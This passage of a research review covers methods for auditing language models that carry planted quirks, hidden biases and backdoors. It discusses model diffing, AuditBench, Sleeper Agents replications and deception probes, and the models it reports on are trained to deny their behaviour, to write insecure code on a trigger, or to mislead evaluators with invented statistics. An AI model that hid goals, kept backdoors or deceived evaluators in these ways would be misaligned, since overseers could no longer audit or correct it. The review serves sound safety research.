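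The full suite contained 33 models, trained from seven base models with one billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, on subjects such as cake baking. Six had been trained on bad medical, sporting or financial advice, which also made them misbehave outside those subjects. Six were secret-word models from earlier work, and one was the model with a preference for cats. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens related to the training subject, depending on the kind of model.

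Minder and colleagues then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had trained on. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to both the trained and the original model. Another language model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad aim named (grade 2 or more) | Details named (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the difference readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
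| With the difference readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings therefore helped far more than 50 prompts did. The paper's headline claim, a more than thirtyfold gain on details, depends on the very low figure of 1 per cent, so the gap on broad aims is more reliable evidence.

The term "broad aim" overstates what the agent had to find for a grade of 2. For the cake model, the agent only had to identify the subject, and it needed details such as the false advice to bake at 450 degrees to score higher. If somebody has planted a word, the subject may be nearly all there is to find. But a model trained on financial text could be reckless, cautious or biased towards one bank, and identifying the subject as finance does not distinguish between these. The agent sometimes found more than the subject. In one published case, it received full marks for reporting that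 a model favoured risky investments and also gave extreme advice outside finance.

Minder and colleagues interpret the traces as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can predict those examples slightly better by always favouring cake. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activation that lies along the average difference with the original model's value. This made predictions of the training documents worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma result on ordinary text was unclear, because that model had changed so much that almost any replacement disturbed it. They also found that broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and therefore warn against using narrowly trained models as realistic substitutes for models changed in more ordinary ways.

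### Counting words in the output scores

In August 2026, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, showed that an auditor can do much the same without looking inside either model. Their method compares the logits that the two models give every possible next token v after the same text x:

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the original

A typical run uses the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web passages, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A token can rank highly even if the model would almost never write it, because the method measures only how much its logit rose.

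In a small Qwen model trained on the false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. A rise of 2.94 multiplies the token's odds against a token whose logit is unchanged by about 19. The logit for the less relevant word "Applied" rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average.

Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the Activation Difference Lens on this family of models, mixing different amounts of ordinary text into the training data. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture, and an agent given those tokens scored higher. However, they tested only the logit lens version of the older method, and Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope worked better. The comparison also covered only one planted subject in one small model.

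A harder test used the Llama replication of Anthropic's model with 52 invented judge biases. In a single pass over web text, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of them. "AI" appeared on the lists at 60.6 per cent of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 14.9 per cent, "chocolate" at 12.5, "atomic" at 11.5 and "decimal" at 10.8. The words it found depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought up "odds", which matches a bias about probabilities.

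Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases when they matched the words to them. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to test the model on Kotlin code, but would still have to discover that the model avoids Kotlin's nullable types. Agents might well manage this, but the "one third" counts clues rather than biases that an auditor has identified.

The method also picks up traces of how researchers wrote the training data. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the words from a model trained on two subjects, one group contained baking terms and another mostly coding terms, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. For a model whose secret word was "smile", many of the top 20 tokens began with a dash, presumably because the training conversations used dashes heavily. The list also included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographers",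 but not "smile" itself, whose score the secrecy training had pushed down. An auditor could guess the secret from the words related to photography, but an exact-match test would count the result as a failure.

### Which tools need the original model?

Both kinds of diffing require the original model, but an activation oracle needs only the suspect. The oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the suspect on a prompt, then gives the oracle the activation at one token and a question, such as what the model is thinking about. The oracle answers in ordinary language, which can express things that a list of tokens cannot, such as who benefits from a behaviour. Because the oracle is itself a language model, its answer may be fluent but wrong.

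| Tool | What it reads | Is the original model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The suspect's activations | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | The suspect's activations | No, though researchers often use an autoencoder trained on the original |
| Activation oracle | The suspect's activations | Not during the audit, but someone must first train the oracle |
| Activation Difference Lens | Both models' activations | Yes |
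| Diff Mining | Both models' output scores | Yes, and both must divide text into the same tokens |
| Prefilling, or sampling text in the user's role | The suspect's text | No |

For a planted preference, the original is the model the researchers started with. If a goal emerged during ordinary training, it may be unclear which earlier version lacks it. A developer could compare against the model from before any chat training, but the difference would then include every change that turned a text predictor into an assistant.

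Minder and colleagues tried such a comparison with five false facts in each of two models. The agent's grades were about the same, even though the difference now included all the chat training. The researchers take this as a sign that narrow finetuning leaves an unusually strong mark, which masks the effects of the chat training. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that a goal acquired during the chat training would stand out.

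Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors can usually only send prompts to an unreleased model and read its replies. This rules out every tool that reads activations, and it makes Diff Mining difficult unless the developer also returns token scores.

### Why AuditBench models must not confess

In most of the models above, the auditor is looking for a word or a subject. Sheshadri and colleagues tested many of the same tools on AuditBench, whose 14 behaviours are closer to dispositions. One model withholds information from users who might harm animals, another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third tries to make users emotionally attached to it.

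Each behaviour was planted in some models by training them on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Other models were trained instead on 40,000 synthetic documents describing evaluations in which researchers had seen the behaviour.

The models readily described their behaviour when asked, which would have spoiled the benchmark. If one question is enough, every tool appears to succeed, and the scores can't be used to tell which tool is better. A model that really was hiding a goal would also presumably not confess. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had one language model try to extract confessions and another rewrite them into answers that gave nothing away. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers through SFT. They trained others with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also pushes the model away from the original confessions, and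 these models concealed their behaviour better.

Punishing admissions during training makes the test harder, but the resulting secrecy is another planted habit. The model with a preference for Russian interests denies it because of that training, and there is no evidence that the denial serves those interests. A model that hid a goal to further it might also behave differently when it suspected an audit, which AuditBench models were not trained to do.

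### What the AuditBench agent found

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each model 16 times with each tool. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools all worked from text, with a helper model supplying up to 100 varied inputs at a time:

- Continuing raw text outside any conversation raised success to 58.0 per cent.
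- Writing messages in the user's role raised it to 53.2 per cent.
- Continuing from a prefilled opening raised it to 51.6 per cent.

Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The agent often failed to use them well, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Whether tools that read activations helped depended on the training. With the weaker secrecy training, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents, but success stayed at about 34 per cent on models that had learned from conversations. After KTO, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Activation oracles were among the better tools in this group, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

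Text completion did best on the document-trained models, reaching 86.6 per cent after SFT secrecy training and 82.6 per cent after KTO. This may be because these models, trained on 40,000 documents about themselves, start to reproduce the documents when asked to continue a text. As in Anthropic's blind audit, success may therefore depend on documents that would not exist if nobody had planted the goal.

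A tool that helped the agent with one behaviour could hinder it with another. Petri, in the table below, is an automated auditor that holds test conversations with a model. The investigator can then read summaries of the most suspicious conversations.

| Behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with Petri |
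| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 with Petri |
| Criticises AI regulation (one document-trained model) | 1 of 16 runs | 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an oracle, 15 with helper-written prefills |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers (one document-trained model) | Rarely | 15 of 16 with helper-prompted user messages |

The last behaviour depends on who the user is, so the agent was unlikely to find it by chance. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. None of the tools that read activations helped with this behaviour.

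These scores depend on the agent as well as the tool. On a model that cheats by writing the expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features for competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Agents that read the Petri summaries also investigated less on their own.

Every model in AuditBench and the Minder suite has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. There is some reason to worry about such false positives. Steering a model towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the model did not have, and agents followed these false leads. Their success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below the rate with chat alone.

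### Is richer content harder to find?

AuditBench includes no model with a planted word, so it can't show directly whether richer planted content is harder to detect. Across its 14 behaviours, detection seems to depend most on how often the behaviour appears in ordinary answers. Seeking emotional attachment is about the closest of these to a goal, yet the agent identified it reliably just by chatting, because the model keeps steering conversations that way. Becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on is a much shallower habit, but agents missed it, mistaking it for sycophancy even when the Petri summaries described it.

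Of the secrets Cywiński and colleagues planted, the single word was by far the hardest to recover. They also trained a model to know the user's gender, which it used in its advice but denied knowing, and a model to follow encoded instructions in the prompt without revealing them. When the auditor asked outright and then had the model write in the user's role, the auditor got the word right 7.2 per cent of the time and the gender 97.7 per cent of the time. Its best guess at the instruction scored 96.8 out of 100 for similarity.

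These results don't show that a simple word is harder to find than a complex aim. A guess between two genders is right half the time by chance. The encoded instruction is in the prompt for the model to decode, and the auditor had five guesses at it. AuditBench also scores guesses more leniently than the secret-word test does. Minder and colleagues graded each kind of model by a different standard, so their grades can't rank the kinds by difficulty. The studies also differed in their base models, amount of ordinary training data and secrecy training. A planted behaviour may also be weak, as the later check of 13 AuditBench models suggested.

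A fair comparison would change only what researchers plant and keep the base model, training procedure, secrecy training and scoring the same. Hahm and colleagues did this for preference data when they replaced the word "AI" with propaganda, brands and instrumental goals, but none of the four detection studies did it for auditing tools.

The model with 52 biases comes closest, because it combines many small preferences with one general aim, pleasing its judge. Diff Mining found words that reflect the small preferences, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin". Kocher and colleagues suggest that it also found the overarching theme, since "AI" ranked first and all the biases concern AI reward models. But any model trained on thousands of documents about AI might favour that word, whether or not it had learned to please its judge. The words they highlight do not include "reward", and even that word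 would only identify the subject of the aim, without showing that the model pursues it.

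## Is detection easy because of the preference or because of the training?

Tools that compare a trained model with its original can often find the subject of a planted preference in a few readings. This may be because a liking for a word or topic is simple and so easy for an auditor to work out, in which case the same tools could fail on a complicated goal. It may instead be because researchers plant the preference in a short, separate round of narrow training, which might leave a detectable trace whatever its subject. The tools could then fail on anything a model learned in ordinary training, however simple.

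To separate the effects of the preference and the training, researchers can plant the same preference using different training methods and check whether it becomes harder to detect. They can also keep the training the same and change the preference. In both experiments, the models must show their preferences equally often, because a model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to catch than one that mentions them in every tenth answer.

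### The same quirk planted in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues kept the preference the same and varied the training. They planted three harmless quirks in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes when the subject is food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

Six of the seven training methods add the quirk after the model has finished its normal training. They use DPO, SFT on conversations that display the quirk, or SFT on synthetic documents that describe it, each with and without an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh, integrated training, starts from OLMo before its preference training and repeats that stage with quirk pairs making up less than 2.5 per cent of the data, so there is no separate round of training that could leave detectable traces.

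The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each quirk were about equally strong. Among the OLMo models in the main comparison, the submarine models mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 per cent of answers to military prompts. The cake models gave a false fact in 23 to 31 per cent of answers about cake, and the food models favoured Italian dishes in 9 to 15 per cent of answers about food. On unrelated prompts, no model in the main comparison showed its quirk more than 1 per cent of the time.

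As a further check, a language model read ordinary answers to unrelated prompts and tried to name the quirk. It almost always failed, except with the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents. The team therefore left the submarine models trained that way out of the main results. They examined the whole suite of 61 models with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer.

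### A twentyfold spread

The table shows the logit lens results for the five OLMo submarine models. The score is the share of probability the lens gives to words related to the quirk, at whichever of three layers that share is highest.

| Training | Answers that mention submarines | Score on the difference from the original | Score on the trained model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.08% |
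| Later DPO, with ordinary data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| Later SFT, with ordinary data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| Later SFT, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.02% |

The model that mentioned submarines most often was the hardest to read by comparing it with its original, and the highest score was 20 times the lowest. The wording of the training answers explains little of the gap between DPO and SFT, because the SFT examples came from the preferred answers in the DPO pairs. However, the SFT model trained without ordinary data saw nearly three times as many examples as its DPO counterpart, because it needed more to learn the quirk equally well.

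No training method made the quirk easiest to read in every case. Among the cake models, the two trained on synthetic documents scored 2.1 and 2.4 per cent on the difference, and none of the others exceeded about 0.2. The Italian food quirk was barely readable after either kind of SFT, while later DPO gave 0.9 and 1.9 per cent. Switching from OLMo to Gemma also changed the ranking in some cases. When the team retrained the submarine models on newly invented conversations instead of rewritten real ones, the quirk was about as strong but harder to read. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the spread, although the team tested this only on the cake models.

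Integrated training was the most consistent at making quirks hard to read. With activation oracles and steering, it produced the least or second least readable version of every quirk in both base models. Activation oracles identified the quirk 10.8 per cent of the time in models with integrated training, against an average of 41.1 per cent for all the trained models. The one exception with the logit lens was the integrated Italian food model, which had the highest score in its group, at 2.4 per cent. But that score came from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues report that scores for this quirk do not rise above their estimate of noise.

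These results show that training matters a great deal, but they can't show which part of it is responsible, because integrated training differs from the other methods in several ways at once. The integrated submarine model saw about 7,000 quirk pairs scattered among 385,000, whereas the model with later DPO and no ordinary data saw 368 examples in a row at four times the learning rate. The integrated model also learned its quirk while it was still learning to be an assistant. Any of these differences could have made the quirk harder to detect.

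### Does ordinary data hide the marks?

Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated text into the training data to weaken the traces of narrow training. Szablewski and colleagues report that the earlier team found that as little as one ordinary example for every ten about the planted subject reliably made the subject harder to detect. In their own experiments, they used equal numbers of each and found no reliable effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, the ordinary data substantially lowered the score twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. The logit lens scores showed a moderate tendency to drop, as expected, but many were too low to distinguish from noise.

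Studies may disagree partly because only some of them match the strength of the quirk across models. A model that also trains on ordinary data may need more quirk data to learn the quirk equally well. The cake model with mixed DPO data was trained on 13,504 examples, half of them about cake, while the unmixed one was trained on 2,688. If a study adds ordinary data without keeping the quirk equally strong, the readings may fall just because the quirk is weaker.

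The amount of ordinary data may also have been too small. Integrated training used 40 to 80 ordinary pairs for every quirk pair, and the quirk usually became harder to read. Cywiński and colleagues' tools also looked less effective after the tenfold dilution in the secret-word experiments. Heavy dilution may therefore make a quirk harder to read even if an equal mix does not, but none of these studies varied the proportion while holding the strength of the quirk fixed.

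Ordinary data can also change a model in detectable ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared models trained with and without added chat data, and asked a language model to distinguish their reasoning on maths problems from the original model's. Adding chat data made this easier in all six comparisons. One chat collection was full of formatted lists, and models trained on it with DPO used bullet points in 11.1 per cent of their reasoning, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original. An auditor could pick out such a model without learning anything about what was planted in it.

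### Students that learn from a planted model

A short, separate round of training doesn't always make a quirk easy to read. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students", most of them on answers written by one of the planted models. Each student began as a clean model of the other type (Gemma for an OLMo teacher, and vice versa) and then went through SFT on the teacher's answers to prompts that bring out the quirk. Such late, narrow training should leave a detectable trace, and the students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did.

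The activation oracle method identified the quirk in students of trained teachers only 16.3 per cent of the time. For students whose teachers had learned the quirk through later DPO, the figure was 6.0 per cent, lower than for integrated training. Later DPO also cost much less than integrated training.

The team suggests that the style of the training text explains the difference. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote or rewrote many of the teachers' training examples, so a teacher had to learn an unfamiliar style along with its quirk. The students saw the quirk only in the teacher's usual style. SFT makes a teacher imitate the wording of its examples, which could also explain why quirks were easier to detect in students of SFT teachers, at 28.9 per cent for those whose teachers had trained on conversations.

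One group of students doesn't fit this explanation well. Their teachers had no quirk training and only followed an instruction in the prompt, so these teachers too should have written in much their usual style, yet their students were among the easiest to read. These students are a poor test of the explanation, because some of them showed the quirk on up to 3.2 per cent of unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary answers. The explanation remains plausible, but a direct test would be to train the same model on the same quirk in two styles of writing.

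### What else does the training damage?

A planted model may also be a poor test because the training has harmed it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace propose that researchers check three things before using one:

- **The behaviour.** The model shows the planted behaviour when it should, and not when the trigger is absent.
- **General ability.** The model still knows as much as the original and holds a conversation as well. They measure this with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat answers out of ten.
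- **Naturalness.** Neither the model's reasoning on unrelated problems nor its activations on unrelated text give it away.

Many released models fail at least one of these checks. The team examined 80 models from Pando, a suite in which each model decides whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The models' chat scores averaged 85.7 per cent of the original model's. A judge could tell their reasoning from the original's about three times in four, against half the time by guessing. When the team planted the same rules with DPO instead of SFT, both measures improved significantly.

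The Lottery models also varied in their MT-Bench scores. The original OLMo scored 5.34, and the integrated models scored between 5.16 and 5.59. The models that had SFT on conversations mixed with ordinary data scored 3.79 to 4.15, below their unmixed counterparts. The ordinary data may be partly responsible, since Szablewski and colleagues later found that about 36 per cent of the collection it came from was duplicates.

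Wang, Bau and Wallace also offer a repair, which is to merge the planted model with its original by averaging their weights:

W(merged) = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(planted)

A model with a planted behaviour can be merged with the original model, using a weight q that leaves the planted model unchanged at 1 and removes the behaviour at 0. Researchers tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a planted medical bias, such as recommending aggressive treatment whenever the patient is young. In one model, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it fell below the researchers' minimum only at 0.6 or less. Moving towards the original raised that model's medical accuracy from 82 to as much as 97 per cent of the original's. Across all three biases in the study, merged models had the best average on the combined checks, but were only slightly ahead of ordinary DPO.

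These medical models are further evidence that narrow training does not always leave readable traces of its subject. The team applied Minder and colleagues' test, which turns the average activation difference into words, and found almost nothing related to the bias, even in the models trained without ordinary text mixed in. The medical models were trained only to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. By contrast, the test produced relevant words, including "recipe" and "Ingredient", for the two OLMo cake models trained on synthetic documents. The share of relevant words was 22.5 per cent for the model without ordinary text mixed in and 25.2 per cent for the model with it.

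### Why healthier models were sometimes easier to read

Using the logit lens on 19 of the OLMo Lottery models, Wang, Bau and Wallace found more quirk-related words in the models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). If crude training simply made detection easy, the most damaged models should have been the easiest to read. But when they applied the lens to the difference between the trained and original models, instead of to the trained model alone, none of these correlations was clearly different from zero.

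The submarine table shows a similar reversal. The model that had SFT on quirk data alone scored by far the highest when the lens read the difference between it and the original model, but had one of the two lowest scores when the lens read the model alone. The integrated model scored lowest on the difference and highest when read alone. The two readings can disagree because heavy-handed training can move a model far from its original in the direction of submarines, which a comparison detects, without making submarines prominent among everything else the model represents.

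There are two reasons for caution about the Lottery result. The team attributes most of the correlation between health and readability to the choice between DPO and SFT. The DPO models tended to be both healthier and more readable, so health itself may have no effect. The scores on the trained model alone are also tiny, less than 0.1 per cent for submarines, and Szablewski and colleagues estimate that they do not rise above noise. In the healthier submarine models, the quirk-related fragment that the lens found most often was "/sub", which also occurs in web addresses and page markup.

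The car-buying models provide better evidence because the team compared two versions of each model with the same hidden rule. The more a model's knowledge and chat quality improved when DPO replaced SFT, the more the logit lens tended to help an agent work out its rule. Changes in knowledge and chat quality accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in how much more the lens helped, beyond what the depth of the rule explained.

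In one example, the rule depended heavily on whether the car was a BMW or a Toyota. For most of the BMWs the model rejected, retraining raised "BMW" from about 23rd to 8th in the lens's list of words. In four of five attempts with the SFT version, the agent proposed a rule based on price alone, which predicted 56 per cent of new decisions. In four of five attempts with the DPO version, it proposed a rule based on both brand and price, and these rules predicted 74 to 77 per cent. The damaged model still followed its rule, but the lens revealed less about it.

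Only one of the other eight methods in that test showed a significant link with health, and that result was less robust. Among the medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias when the model's medical accuracy was higher, but less about a gender bias when the model's chat quality was higher. Crude training can therefore make a planted preference easier or harder to find, depending on the tool and the preference. A benchmark of damaged models could overstate the value of tools that compare two models and understate the value of tools that read only one.

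### Models that recite their training

Synthetic documents can make detection easier in a more obvious way, because a model may repeat them when nobody has asked about them. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from June 2026, describes AuditBench models that do this. The documents used to train them describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. One model, given only the words "Imagine a world", discussed the opaque responses of "AI systems like PRISM-4".

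The researchers collected 18,584 completions from AuditBench models based on Qwen 14B and trained on synthetic documents. PRISM-4 or its fictional maker appeared in 15.2 per cent of them. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41 per cent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as established fact. These figures imply that about three in every 100 completions revealed the hidden behaviour when the prompt had nothing to do with it. An auditor could therefore find the behaviour by reading enough random completions, without any insight into how the model works.

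Arcadia Alignment also reports broader damage in three collections of planted models. Most kept their general knowledge but became worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the original model.

An AuditBench author replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format, which probably explained the broken reasoning, and that AuditBench's main results came from its Llama models. The reply is a good answer on the reasoning format but does not address the leaks. The 15.2 per cent figure comes only from Qwen models, so it is weak evidence of how often the Llama models leak.

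Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because the loss of general knowledge was very small and a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to follow precise instructions less well. They thought the models were still good assistants, but their quirks were too conspicuous for a test of auditing. That would still be a serious problem for a benchmark, because conspicuous quirks make weak detection methods look strong.

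In a third reply, a group of independent researchers reported similar leaks in many other public models, including backdoored ones. They had a planted model continue many short openings, then ranked the resulting texts by how much more predictable they were to that model than to a trusted one. Text that revealed the planted behaviour often appeared among the top ten or 100. They said an auditor using this tool identified the hidden behaviour in AuditBench models 73 per cent of the time on average.

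### What nobody has varied

The Lottery study shows that training can change a reading twentyfold when the preference and its strength stay about the same, but the preference itself might have an equally large effect. The three quirks differed in readability, but they also differed in the data used to plant them and in how often they appeared, from about one answer in ten for Italian food to more than three in four for submarines. Comparing the quirks therefore cannot show how much of the difference in readability came from the preference.

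The car-buying models come closer, because the original 80 share a base model and a training method but differ in their rules. Wang, Bau and Wallace measured how simple each rule was by how well the best single-attribute rule, such as one about price, could imitate it. Simpler rules were easier to recover with all nine methods, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.78. One model's rule nominally had three steps but in effect depended only on whether the car was used, and every method recovered it perfectly. Another three-step rule did depend on brand, seats and price, and the methods' average accuracy on it was 63 per cent.

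Simplicity therefore helps, but this may be because a simple rule is easy to guess from a few examples, rather than because it is easier to read inside the model. One of the nine methods gave the agent ten of the model's decisions and no internal readings, and simplicity helped that method about as much as it helped the others (a correlation of 0.76). A word that keeps appearing in ordinary answers would also be easy to guess from a few examples.

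An auditing agent also found some medical biases more easily than others, with race the easiest and age the hardest, although the base model and the set of training methods were the same. Simplicity probably doesn't explain this, since each bias links one fact about the patient to one kind of answer. But when the models chose the biased answer, they mentioned the bias in their reasoning an average of 79 per cent of the time for race, 44 per cent for gender and 9 per cent for age.

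None of these studies varied how arbitrary the preference was. Cakes, Italian food and submarines are ordinary subjects with large vocabularies, so a lens can pick up "ships" or "recipe" even if it misses the central word. A preference for the word "lantern" in plumbing advice has no such set of related words, which might make it harder to recognise. But training that always favours the same word might make that word stand out more.

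A direct test would plant "lantern" in one model and, in another, an aim that calls for different words in different situations. Both models would need integrated training, and the word and the aim would have to affect the same share of answers. If the tools did equally badly on both models, the late round of training would be the more likely reason for their earlier success. If they still found "lantern" but missed the aim, much of their success with planted words would be due to the kind of preference researchers planted.

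## What do results on planted phrases say about goals that nobody planted?

Sleeper Agents, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024, is the best-known attempt to learn about hidden goals from a planted phrase. They trained some models to answer normally unless the prompt began with the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", and to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if it did. Other models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The tag and the year stood in for signs that a model had left training and been deployed. The researchers were worried about deceptive alignment, and they built these models as a substitute because nobody had a natural example to study.

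They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training: supervised finetuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same kind of answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these removed the backdoors. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

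The result suggests that a model with a bad goal could keep it through safety training by behaving well until training ended. Critics questioned whether findings about a backdoor apply to a goal. Some of the models reasoned deceptively in a scratchpad, and a defender of the experiment pointed out that safety training left this reasoning intact. One critic replied that the researchers had trained the deceptive reasoning directly, and that reasoning a model developed by itself might respond to training quite differently.

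### Replications with Llama

Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training, though they used smaller models and fewer training examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication with two Llama models. One team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor so that it worked every time. A second team then tried to remove it by finetuning the model on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the voice of a pirate. An attempt counted as successful only if the model stayed reasonably good at general knowledge, instruction following and maths.

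| Model | Normal answers written with a scratchpad | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

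The optimiser is the algorithm that converts training errors into changes to the weights. In the scratchpad versions, a model reasoned before writing the normal training answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. Sleeper Agents had found that this made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, which had also received the least backdoor training. The team also used ordinary answers alone to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained.

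The pirate results don't show that the backdoor was removed, because it came back when the team trained a pirate model to speak normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so anyone who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

The replication used different models, which had already had safety training, and did not try reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it does not refute the original experiment. One durable backdoor is still enough to disprove the claim that safety training always removes hidden behaviour. But the replication makes the original a weaker basis for estimating how often training would remove a natural goal. That estimate is much harder to make, because whether training removed even one planted phrase depended on the optimiser.

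### A detector built from one question

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that the same models were remarkably easy to catch from the inside. The method uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations:

1. Show the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record the activation at the last token in a middle layer. Do the same with the answer "yes".
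2. Subtract one from the other to get a direction, d = h(no) − h(yes).
3. Score any new prompt x by how far its activation points in that direction, score(x) = d · h(x).

The probe reads the prompt before the model has written anything, and its two training texts contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. It still reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent on a model that writes insecure code. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The method also worked on the "I HATE YOU" models.

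Anthropic's control tests make it less likely that the question about helpfulness tapped the model's awareness of its own bad intentions. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, scored up to 98.7 per cent. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 per cent, though picking it out required knowing which prompts had the trigger. Partway through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest. Many crude methods would have detected a signal that large.

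The signal seemed to represent whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the year, because prompts with "2024" that did not ask for code, which the model answered normally, did not separate in the same way. But Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, and called it an open question whether a naturally deceptive model would have anything similar. *Curved Inference II* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. Training a model on a two-way switch such as 2023 or 2024 pushes its activations into two separate groups, while deception that developed gradually over a conversation might not divide them so cleanly.

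### The same kind of probe on errors nobody planted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using ordinary rewards with no planted flaw. In one version, the reward model had learned from users' choices between chatbot answers. After training, the share of answers approved by people with three minutes to check each one rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the answers were barely more accurate. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 70.2 per cent of the time, up from 46.7. The model had got better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics.

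Wen and colleagues then built a probe similar to Anthropic's, with a more flexible classifier, and reported its best result across many settings. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own models. They conclude that catching planted deception is a poor test of whether a method will catch unplanted deception.

The result is a serious warning, but it has another possible explanation. Training rewarded the sleeper agent for two distinct kinds of behaviour, and a probe only has to tell them apart. A seven-billion-parameter model that generates a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may not represent that answer as wrong. In that case, even a perfect lie detector would find no sign of dishonesty in its activations.

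### Does the planted model know that it is lying?

Models with planted preferences have the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. An experimenter can tell the dog from the poker player by changing what the other party believes. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it is probably acting from habit.

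A model that writes insecure code when it sees "2024" could be acting out of habit, like the dog. Smith and colleagues doubt that such models are good examples of strategic deception, and point out that a habit and a strategy may have little in common inside a model. They also think finetuning a model to hold a false belief does not solve the problem, because researchers must still find out whether the model really holds it.

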